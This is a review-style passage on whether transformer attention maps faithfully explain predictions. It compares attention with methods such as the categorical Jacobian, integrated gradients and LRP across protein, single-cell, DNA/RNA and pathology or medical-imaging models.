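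In a 2024 test on 1,431 proteins, the categorical Jacobian of the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 reached a precision of 0.80 for the top $L/2$ pairs, compared with 0.67 for a linear model fitted to related sequences. A contact predictor trained on ESM-2's attention maps did better, at 0.87, but its training also used known structures, which the Jacobian doesn't use.

Correct contacts don't show that the model computes how a protein folds. Zhang and colleagues looked at 18 natural protein variants that lack part of a structured region. One resembles human myoglobin without two of its helices. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, gave the remaining part almost the same shape as in the complete protein, which left a patch of water-repelling amino acids exposed where the helices would have been. A real fragment would probably not fold like that. AlphaFold2, which isn't built on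 a protein language model, made the same mistake. In further tests, ESM-2 recovered contacts best when given the sequence immediately around the two positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it stores statistics about pairs of short sequence motifs. Oh and Jin warn about this gap between prediction and mechanism, which would remain even if attention matched known contacts perfectly.

### Choosing heads with ten known structures

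In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) compared the two approaches. The attention method ranks heads by their precision on 10 proteins with known structures and averages the corrected maps of the best 10 heads. It needs one forward pass per new protein.

Protein models may have seen close relatives of the test proteins during training, so Thorstenson used recent structures and removed any protein that had similar sequences in a large database. This left only 29 proteins for the main test. The table gives the precision of the top $L/2$ long-range pairs.

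| Model | Ten heads averaged | Best single head | Categorical Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.459 | 0.396 | 0.369 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 0.463 | 0.347 | 0.369 |
| ProtT5-XL | 0.418 | 0.354 | 0.359 |
| ESM-1b | 0.348 | 0.340 | 0.289 |

(For ProtT5-XL, the Jacobian measures changes in the model's internal vectors, because the model lacks a suitable output.)

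The ten heads beat the Jacobian by 9 percentage points on the smaller ESM-2 and by 6 to 9 points on the other models. All four rows use the same 29 proteins, so the results are not independent. On the same hardware, reading the heads was typically about 150 times faster than computing the Jacobian for a small model and 1,600 times faster for the largest.

The attention method had more information than the Jacobian, because its heads were chosen using the answers for ten proteins and the Jacobian used none. Thorstenson acknowledges this and shows that the choice of heads is what matters, since with 50 labelled proteins a fitted regression did no better than a plain average of the best heads. (Thorstenson also credits Rao and colleagues with finding that a plain average beats the regression, but in their results the regression did better, with 53.3% against 49.4% for the top $L/2$ pairs.) A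 fairer comparison would let the Jacobian use the same ten proteins, for instance to learn which substitutions are the most informative.

This hardly matters for predicting contacts, because ten known structures are easy to find. It is a serious problem for discovery. If nobody knows any examples of the relationship in question, the heads can't be ranked, whereas the Jacobian still works.

The test also measures how well scores match the protein's real contacts, not how well they describe the model. Suppose two amino acids touch, but replacing one has no effect on the model's prediction for the other. The Jacobian would give the pair a low score, which the contact test would count as an error even though it describes the model correctly. The ten heads may therefore predict contacts better than the Jacobian without explaining ESM-2's predictions better. To find out, one would have to remove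 those heads and see whether the model gets worse at filling in amino acids that have long-range contacts.

Both methods did far worse on the 29 new proteins than on an older benchmark, where the Jacobian had scored 0.733 on the smaller ESM-2. Thorstenson treats the drop of 30 to 36 points as an upper limit on how much overlap with the training data had raised the older scores. The new proteins may be harder, and the two test sets use different atoms to measure the 8 ångströms, which could explain some of the drop.

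Neither method worked on ProGen2, a protein model that generates sequences from left to right. The best single head in its largest version scored 0.193 on the older benchmark, compared with 0.678 for the smaller ESM-2. Averaging ten heads gave 0.112, and a version of the Jacobian gave 0.056. Each position in such a model can attend only to earlier ones, which may make it harder to represent a symmetric relationship like contact. But Thorstenson tested only two models from one family, and they differ from the other models in several ways.

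### From protein contacts to gene regulation

The single-cell models Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene activity measured in millions of individual cells, with genes as tokens. Some genes produce proteins that switch other genes on or off, and researchers have similarly used the attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

Kendiukhov (2026) tested this practice in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. Most of the results are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure that Rai and Ganguly call the AUC. The curve plots the share of true cases scoring above a cut-off against the share of false cases scoring above it, as the cut-off changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random false one,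 with ties counting as half. If two genes respond to a treatment and three don't, there are six pairs to compare. A score that ranks five of them correctly has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83, while guessing scores 0.5, as before.

A high AUROC can accompany a useless list of top candidates when true cases are rare. In one test on kidney cells, scGPT's attention had an AUROC of up to 0.93 for known regulatory pairs. But only 51 of about 3.7 million candidate pairs were known, and hardly any of those 51 appeared among each gene's highest-scoring targets. As the number of cells grew from 200 to 1,000, the AUROC improved while the lists of top targets got worse in all nine runs.

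Other comparisons with databases gave mixed results. On brain tissue, scGPT's attention scored between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than chance. This is weak evidence against attention, because even methods designed to infer gene networks scored only 0.52 to 0.53 on similar data. In a larger version of Geneformer, attention in the first layer matched known interactions between proteins (0.64), and attention in layer 15 matched known regulation (0.75). Without the study's further tests, the layer 15 result would have looked like good evidence that regulation can be read from attention.

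### A baseline that ignores the regulator

Kendiukhov's main test used experiments instead of databases. Researchers had run a large screen on K562 cells, a human leukaemia line, in which they reduced the activity of one gene at a time (knockdown) and measured which other genes changed. For each of 280 knockdowns, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by Geneformer's attention between them and the knocked-down gene. The attention scores came from layer 13, chosen in advance because it had worked best on brain tissue. For comparison, Kendiukhov also ranked them by how closely their activity correlated with that of the knocked-down gene in untreated cells.

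The simplest rankings used one property of each gene, either its variance, its average activity, or its dropout rate (the share of cells where the measurement detects no activity). The table also includes a second cell line, RPE1, from the retina.

| Score | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Average activity | 0.84 | 0.851 |
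| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| All three, plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

In K562 cells, attention did no better than a correlation that requires no transformer, and variance did much better than both. The K562 figures for single properties come from 151 knockdowns instead of 280, but a supplementary test on 269 knockdowns supports the same conclusion, with scores of 0.887 for variance and 0.787 for the best attention layer.

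A gene's variance is the same whichever other gene is knocked down, so ranking by variance produces practically the same list for every knockdown and contains no information about which genes regulate which. The ranking still works because some genes change easily in response to almost anything. An attention score can also do well by favouring these genes, so an AUROC of 0.704 is not evidence of regulation.

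This kind of trivial baseline doesn't rule out that attention adds something of its own. To test that, Kendiukhov trained a logistic regression to predict which genes change, first from the three gene properties alone and then with attention as a fourth input:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{mean}+\beta_2\,\text{variance}+\beta_3\,\text{dropout}+\beta_4\,\text{attention}$$

The regression had to make predictions for knockdowns it hadn't seen. Adding attention as the fourth input should have raised the AUROC if attention contained extra information, but the AUROC changed by −0.0004 (95% interval −0.001 to 0). Adding correlation didn't help either. The result held for a model that can combine inputs non-linearly, and for tests on genes that the regression hadn't seen.

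Kendiukhov also matched each gene that changed with unchanged genes of similar activity, variance and dropout rate. Attention still scored 0.609 on the matched genes, which suggests that it contained some information beyond these properties, but adding it to the regression again made no difference. The 0.609 appears to be an average over separate knockdowns, while the regression pools all of them, so attention may give a small advantage in ranking genes within some knockdowns that the pooled test misses.

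RPE1 cells are the exception to the tie between attention and correlation, with attention scoring clearly higher over 1,167 knockdowns (0.747 against 0.658). But variance alone scored higher still, and adding attention to the gene properties raised the AUROC by just 0.0001, so comparing attention only with correlation would have overstated its value. Kendiukhov concludes that attention reflects these properties better than correlation does. In a smaller experiment that increased the activity of genes in K562 cells, correlation scored higher than attention (0.65 against 0.55).

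### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known gene regulation, then removed some of them. Removing the top 5, 10 or 20 left the AUROC for K562 knockdowns at 0.703 or 0.704. Removing the top 50 lowered it to 0.701, which was not a statistically significant drop. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

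The supplement gives reasons for doubt. Removing 50 random heads had no significant effect, so the drop after removing 20 probably depended on which heads were drawn. Some interventions left the AUROC exactly unchanged, including removing every head in layer 14 and switching off the feed-forward network in layer 15, while switching off the one in layer 8 lowered it. This would be expected if the attention scores were read at layer 13, where the starting value was also 0.704, because changes in later layers can't affect earlier ones. The database ranking probably favoured heads in later layers, as layer 15 matched the database best. If both are true, removing many of the top heads could not have changed the result, whatever those heads do.

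Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed the model's internal vectors and outputs, but that check doesn't help if the AUROC was calculated from an earlier layer. More basically, the experiment measures how removing heads affects the remaining attention scores, not the model's own predictions, so it is weak evidence about whether Geneformer relies on these heads. The baseline and the regression provide much stronger evidence against inferring gene regulation from attention, and neither depends on the removals.

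The knockdown and removal tests cover only Geneformer. The study also has no positive control, meaning a case where the tests find regulatory information that is known to be present. Without one, a null result could mean that the tests can't detect such information. Kendiukhov acknowledges this but argues that no known method recovers regulation across the whole genome, so none can serve as a control. A partial substitute would be to add an artificial score containing a known amount of information about the true targets, and see how much information it takes to improve the regression.

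### Two corrections that give opposite answers

The paper gives two figures for how much of the match between attention and known regulation remains after a correction for gene activity. Attention loses 76% of its signal by one figure and retains 97% by the other. The supplement shows that the two figures come from corrections for different things.

For the 76% figure, Kendiukhov predicted each attention score from activity statistics of the genes involved and subtracted the prediction. The AUROC fell from 0.66 for the original scores to 0.54 for the remainder, so the part above chance shrank from 0.16 to 0.04. For the 97% figure, Kendiukhov instead controlled for the correlation between the two genes' activity. The association between attention and known regulation fell only from 0.363 to 0.353.

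Both can be true because attention mostly reflects which genes are active and variable, which has little to do with whether two particular genes rise and fall together. This undermines the claim in the paper's title that attention captures co-expression. The supplement itself identifies properties of single genes as the main confounder. Someone who corrected only for co-expression would have wrongly concluded that attention had passed the test.

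### Simulated mutation in DNA and RNA

Researchers also train transformers on DNA and RNA, whose sequences consist of four bases. Farooq and colleagues list the interpretation of attention among the field's challenges. A common post hoc method is simulated mutagenesis, which replaces each base with each of the three others and records the change in the model's output:

$$\Delta_{i,b}=f(x_{i\to b})-f(x)$$

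For a sequence of 150 bases, this takes 451 forward passes. A negative value means the mutation lowers the output, so the original base supported the prediction. The method needs no artificial baseline, because every altered input is a sequence that could exist. Like leave-one-out, it can miss redundant evidence, so one has to mutate two copies of a binding site together.

One can study pairs of bases by recording how each mutation changes the model's predictions at all other positions, as the categorical Jacobian does for proteins. RNA folds by pairing its bases, so mutating one base should change the prediction for its partner. *The DNA dialect* (Veiner and Supek, 2026) mentions Species-LM, a fungal DNA model whose "nucleotide dependency maps" researchers use to infer RNA structure. Thorstenson expects that attention heads could also be used to find contacts in DNA and RNA, but hasn't tested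 this.

Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos (2026) compared attention with integrated gradients in *A Transformers Analysis Pipeline (TrAP) to Evaluate LINE-1 RNA Sequence Content*. LINE-1 is a stretch of DNA that can copy itself to new places in the genome. Their transformer classifies short pieces of RNA as coming from a human-specific LINE-1 family, a broader primate group, or neither, with 96% accuracy. For 900 pieces of RNA, they calculated the last-layer attention each token received, averaged over heads, and compared it with the token's integrated gradients score. The rank correlation across the LINE-1 tokens was 0.01.

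They conclude that raw attention is not a reliable measure of importance. That may well be right, but this comparison doesn't establish it, because two unrelated rankings could both be wrong. As in Chlenski and colleagues' comparison, one set of scores is signed and the other isn't, which can hide a real relationship. Comparing attention with the absolute values of the signed scores would have avoided this problem.

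The integrated gradients scores had little independent support. The highest-scoring tokens were 1.16 times as common as expected at one end of ORF2, a LINE-1 gene (95% interval 1.02 to 1.29). This was the only significant enrichment among eight regions, so it could be due to chance. Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos describe this analysis as exploratory and say perturbation experiments are needed to show whether the sequences matter biologically.

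The token design makes both maps harder to interpret. Each token covers 17 bases and overlaps the next by 16, so most bases belong to 17 tokens. Hiding one token removes almost no information, because its neighbours contain nearly all the same bases. The model also assigns the roughly 8.6 billion possible 17-base sequences (counting a sequence and its reverse complement as one) to 65,536 tokens, so each token represents about 130,000 sequences.

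Simulated mutation avoids the overlap problem, because changing one base changes every token that contains it. It could also show which of the two maps better identifies the bases that affect the model's output. A researcher could mutate the same number of bases in the stretches ranked highest by attention, in those ranked highest by absolute integrated gradients score, and in random stretches, then measure how much the model's score for its original answer changes. If mutating the attention stretches changed the score no more than mutating random ones, that would support the conclusion that Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos drew from the correlation.

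## Checking attention in medical images

Doctors can often mark where the disease is in a medical image, and researchers can check a heatmap against those marks. But models also predict things that pathologists can't reliably see, such as whether a tumour has a mutation in a particular gene. Nobody can draw the correct map for those tasks in advance. Researchers therefore hope that heatmaps will reveal something new, but errors in the maps are hard to notice.

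### One label for thousands of patches

A scanned tissue slide usually comes with a single label, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". The slides used in *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) averaged about 10,000 patches each. Training on such labels is called multiple instance learning, and many researchers use attention pooling to combine the patches. They often publish the attention weights as a heatmap, and *SCALE* (2026) describes the weights as a measure of each patch's relative contribution to the prediction. *GCE-MIL* (2026) objects that training adjusts the weights only to get the label right, which doesn't make them good evidence.

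In a slide with 10,000 patches, the average attention weight is 0.0001, so researchers rescale the weights before plotting them. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales each slide's weights to run from 0 to 1, so the patch with the highest weight gets the brightest colour whether or not the slide contains a tumour. This may help explain why *DTFD-MIL* (2022), which used the same rescaling, found bright regions in its attention maps of tumour-free slides.

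A single patch with little attention can contribute more than the brightest one, and thousands of dim patches can together outweigh a bright region. In this invented example, each patch contributes its weight times its class score, and a positive total means "tumour":

| Region | Patches | Weight of each | Class score of each | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 100 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
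| Dim | 9,900 | about 0.00005 | −1 | −0.5 |

The total is −0.3, so the model predicts "no tumour". The heatmap highlights the region that supports "tumour", and the region that determined the prediction is almost invisible. The heatmap also cannot show that the dim region is evidence against a tumour.

Hense and colleagues show this kind of conflict in a real slide of a head and neck tumour, where the model missed an infection with human papillomavirus (HPV). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) indicated evidence for an infection at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. A pathologist found a higher density of immune cells at the border, a known sign of HPV. The attention map didn't separate the two regions or explain the negative prediction.

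### Bags of digits with known evidence

To test explanations against a known answer, Hense and colleagues replaced slides with "bags" of handwritten digits and defined three tasks:

- **Four classes:** decide whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither.
- **For and against:** decide whether the bag contains more different digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9.
- **Neighbours:** decide whether the bag contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4.

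In the second task, a 5 is evidence against a "yes". In the third, a 2 matters only if there is also a 1 or a 3. The table shows how well each method ranked supporting digits highest and opposing digits lowest in an attention-pooling model. A perfect score is 1. The "single-patch" method runs the model on one digit at a time and uses the prediction as that digit's score. The version of LRP used here handles attention as CP-LRP does.

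| Method | Four classes | For and against | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Single-patch | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

In a small transformer, LRP came first on all three tasks and attention again did little better than random on two of them.

These scores understate how well attention finds important digits. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) repeated two of the tasks and also scored the ranking of supporting digits separately. On the four-class task, attention found the supporting digits almost as well as the post hoc single-patch method, scoring 0.868 compared with 0.879. Random scores got 0.306. Attention failed to rank opposing digits lowest, but its weights have no sign, so they can't be expected to do that.

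Hense and colleagues also tried an additive model, which was less accurate on every task. On the neighbours task, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for attention pooling and 0.92 for the transformer. It probably did worse because a sum of separate scores can't represent how a digit's meaning depends on the other digits.

### Four sets of tissue slides

Nobody knows the correct score for every patch of a real slide, so Hense and colleagues used a deletion test, scored by the area under the curve of the model's prediction (lower is better). The tasks were to detect tumour in lymph nodes, distinguish two types of lung cancer, and detect HPV and mutations in TP53, a gene often mutated in cancer. Each table cell gives the result for attention pooling and then for the transformer. For the transformer, "attention" means rollout.

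| Method | Lymph nodes | Lung cancer type | HPV | TP53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Single-patch | 0.61 / 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 0.99 |
| LRP | 0.51 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.31 / 0.24 |

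LRP came first in all eight comparisons. Hense and colleagues conclude that attention was faithful only in the simple task of detecting tumour in lymph nodes. That seems too harsh, because attention also clearly beat random scores on TP53. In the transformer, it also beat the single-patch method and integrated gradients on that task. For HPV, though, attention was barely better than random.

The test also favours methods that give positive scores to patches supporting the predicted class and negative scores to patches counting against it. Removing a patch that counts against the class raises the model's score for that class, and an attention ranking can't avoid removing such patches early. Attention may therefore identify influential patches and still score badly. Failing to separate supporting patches from opposing ones is still a serious failing for a pathologist who wants to know what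 supports the diagnosis.

### Sixty combinations of task and model

The same group then compared six explanation methods in a much larger evaluation, *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026). It covered ten data sets, two patch encoders and three kinds of model: attention pooling, a transformer, and Mamba, a newer design for long sequences. The tasks included predicting classes, continuous measurements and survival.

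They removed 1% of a slide's patches at a time, once starting with the least important patches and once with the most important. Like Achtibat and colleagues, they then measured the gap between the two resulting curves. The test needs no annotations, so anyone with a trained model can run it.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removing patches doesn't create unnatural inputs, because these models accept any number of patches. This is an advantage over deleting words or blacking out pixels, but a very small set of patches can evidently still be a strange input. On the misclassified HPV slide, the single-patch method gave every patch a score between 0.95 and 0.97, although the model's score for the whole slide was close to 0.

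They ranked the six methods and a random baseline on every slide. The single-patch method had the best average rank, 1.8, followed by LRP with 2.1 and integrated gradients with 2.8. Attention and the two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. The best method depended mainly on the model, with LRP ahead for transformers and the single-patch method ahead for attention pooling and Mamba. It is reassuring that the simpler single-patch method did slightly better overall than LRP, which the group had itself adapted to slides.

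Attention usually performed much closer to random than to the three best methods. In one example, an attention-pooling model predicted a score for defective DNA repair in breast cancer. The attention map highlighted much the same structures as the better maps, but it didn't show which ones raised or lowered the score. In another, a transformer predicted survival with kidney cancer, and the attention map highlighted considerably different structures from those in the better maps.

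The main exception was again tumour detection in lymph nodes. With attention pooling and with Mamba, attention was not significantly worse than integrated gradients. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task. A more specific reason may be that a tumour anywhere makes the slide positive, whatever the healthy patches show, so it matters less that attention weights have no sign.

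Even on this task, how well attention finds tumours depends on the kind of model. Pathologists have marked the tumours in these slides, and Chraki and colleagues measured how well attention ranked the tumour patches above the others. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.932 for attention pooling but 0.282 for a transformer. Yet the transformer classified whole slides almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model's attention map can find the tumour.

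### What the better maps revealed

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also checked the heatmaps against gene activity, which other researchers had measured at many separate spots on four breast cancer slides. They divided the slides into regions of up to 100 patches and trained a transformer to predict a gene's total activity in each region. The model was never given the measurements at individual spots, but if it had learned where the gene is active, a good heatmap should match them.

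For the gene FASN, the maps from LRP, integrated gradients and the single-patch method correlated with the measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.64. Attention did consistently worse for both genes. The experiment is valuable because it tests the maps against biological measurements as well as against the model. However, it covers only two genes, chosen partly because models could predict them well.

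A second study examined how the transformer recognised HPV. For each infected patient's slide, the team took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores and used software to count the types of cells in them. The slides fell into four groups and one outlier:

| Group | What the top patches contained | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many immune cells inside the tumour | A known sign of HPV |
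| 2 | Many immune cells outside the tumour, all on slides from the tonsils | The model may recognise the tonsil, where HPV tumours are common |
| 3 | Mostly tumour cells and few immune cells | Possibly a sign that pathologists don't know |
| 4 | No clear pattern | Unclear |

The second group suggests that the model used a shortcut, like the markers on the chest X-rays, since recognising the tonsil is different from recognising an infection. The third group is the most interesting because, on five of its slides, a pathologist found no typical signs of HPV and instead saw features of uninfected tumours. The model may have found a new pattern or another shortcut. The data set has only 42 infected slides, so these groups are hypotheses to test on other patients.

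All these maps score each patch separately. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symb-xMIL* that such heatmaps don't explain how a model combines evidence from different regions. A map can highlight both immune cells and tumour cells without showing whether the model's prediction depended on the combination of the two.

### Training attention to be better evidence

Instead of replacing attention maps, Chraki and colleagues tried to improve them. CAR-MIL gives the model a second set of attention weights, which uses the same patch vectors and the same classifier. Training minimises

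$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\mu\,\mathcal L_{\text{diff}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{near}}$$

The first term rewards correct predictions from the main attention weights. The second rewards a large difference between the evidence that the two sets of weights give for the correct class. The third keeps the scores behind the two sets close together, so the difference must come from small changes in attention. The constants $\mu$ and $\lambda$ set the balance among the terms. The main map should then show evidence for the class, and the second map evidence against it.

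This worked well on the bags of digits. The combined score for supporting and opposing digits rose from 0.531 to 0.897 on the four-class task and from 0.615 to 0.846 on the neighbours task. On the four-class task, the score for supporting digits alone stayed at 0.868, so the whole improvement came from the second map for the opposing digits.

The results on real slides were mixed. The two versions of CAR-MIL measured the distance between the two sets of scores differently. One version raised the score for ranking tumour patches in lymph nodes from 0.932, with ordinary attention pooling, to 0.948, and the other lowered it to 0.917. The version that lowered it was more accurate at predicting TP53 mutations and classifying breast tissue, so better predictions didn't come with a better attention map. Adding the same training to the transformer raised its score only from 0.282 to 0.326.

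When Chraki and colleagues removed the top-scoring patches, CAR-MIL's confidence fell smoothly, while the ordinary model's didn't. But they ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between its two maps, so the result doesn't test the main attention map alone. The curves also come from separately trained models, which may respond differently to missing patches regardless of which map ranks them. The same problem affects the test of the group's earlier method in *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology* (2026), where removing the top patches also lowered confidence more than in an ordinary model. In the later comparison, that method ranked tumour patches no better than ordinary attention (0.929).

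### When the faithfulness test misleads

A model for scans usually expects a complete image, so a researcher who removes a patch has to put something in its place. Slides mostly avoid this problem. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied how much the choice of replacement matters. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, then removed patches in order of importance. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, for random scores and the two best methods.

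| What replaced the patch | Random | Gradient-weighted rollout | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value far darker than any in the scans | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| A value far brighter than any in the scans | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| The darkest value in the same scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Nothing: the attention mask hid the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

When patches are replaced with the extreme dark value, even the best maps look hardly better than random, probably because the replacement disrupts the model so much that the order of the patches hardly matters. Hiding patches with the attention mask separates the methods much more clearly, and Poolpol and colleagues recommend it. The same two methods lead in every row, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The changes in ranking between replacements, which Poolpol and colleagues also stress, are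 therefore less of a concern than the risk that a poor replacement makes a useful map look worthless.

Their second warning is about comparing maps for one class with maps that are the same for all classes. With the attention mask, last-layer attention scored 0.407 and rollout 0.413, clearly worse than GradCAM's 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues then averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, which removed the information about the class. GradCAM's score worsened to 0.475 and gradient-weighted rollout's to 0.409, so attention did as well or better. The averaged maps also treated negative gradients differently, so the loss of class information wasn't the only change. The result still suggests that attention does worse largely because it contains no information about the class.

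The study covers one model, which was right on only 57% of the test scans. An explanation can be faithful to an inaccurate model, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the tests, but the ranking of methods may differ for a more accurate model.

### Maps that point at the disease

Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, compared three kinds of map with boxes that medical experts had drawn around the disease. They used 50 images from each of four data sets: colon polyps, breast tumours on MRI, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone X-rays. They trained four vision transformers on each data set, one from scratch and three with different kinds of pretraining. They made the maps with last-layer attention, GradCAM, and Chefer and colleagues' earlier method, which combines gradients and relevance scores from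 all layers.

One test checked whether the brightest point lay inside the expert's box. Attention did better than Chefer and colleagues' method in 10 of the 16 models and tied with it in two. The other test drew a box around the brightest 5% of pixels and measured its overlap with the expert's box. Chefer and colleagues' method did better than attention on this test in 13 models. Chung and colleagues therefore suggest using attention to find the single most important location and Chefer and colleagues' method for most other purposes.

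The brightest point varied greatly between models with similar accuracy. These are the results for attention on colon polyps:

| How the model started | Accuracy | Brightest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 96.0% | 96% |
| Pretrained with labels | 99.7% | 36% |
| Pretrained without labels (DINO) | 99.6% | 68% |
| Pretrained without labels (MAE) | 99.6% | 96% |

The most accurate model had the worst heatmap. A hospital that switched to a slightly more accurate model could therefore get much worse heatmaps, and it would not be able to detect this by measuring accuracy.

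For breast tumours, no method's average overlap exceeded 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores are low partly because of the test, which draws a box around the brightest 5% of pixels, so the box must cover at least 5% of the image. If the tumour's box covers 1%, the overlap can't exceed 0.2 even for a perfect map. Boxes around large areas make scores too high instead, because almost any bright point falls inside them.

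GradCAM did badly in this study. On breast MRI, the brightest point of its map was inside the expert's box in at most 12% of images. Yet it was one of the two most faithful methods in Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI study. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and data differ. The studies also measured different things. This one tested whether a map points to the disease, while Poolpol and colleagues tested whether the highlighted areas affect the prediction.

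### What a clinician can conclude from overlap

If the bright area of an attention-pooling map lies over a tumour, a clinician can conclude that the model gave the patches there more weight than the others. The overlap doesn't show that the tumour raised the score for cancer, that the dim areas were unimportant, or that the diagnosis is right. It may also be due to chance. If the tumour covers 60% of the tissue, a randomly placed bright spot will land on it 60% of the time.

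Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, draw a distinction close to the one between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. Overlap between the highlighted region and a tumour supports only causability. To test causal validity, the model's developers can remove the tumour patches and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of patches from elsewhere. Even a large effect wouldn't show which property of the tumour patches mattered, since the model could be responding to how the tissue was stained.

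Evidence of accuracy is also a better reason to trust a diagnostic model than a heatmap is. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, on AI tests that predict biomarkers. The panel considered reliable reference diagnoses, good performance and performance on new patients essential, but explanations only advisable. This is sensible because a model with convincing heatmaps may not work at any hospital, and a trial at several hospitals can show whether it does even if nobody can explain its predictions.

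A pathologist can still use the attention map to decide where to look first, as long as they base the diagnosis on what is visible in the tissue and also examine the dim areas carefully. If the bright area lies over a pen mark or the edge of the slide, the model may be using a shortcut, and the developers should test whether removing that area changes the prediction.
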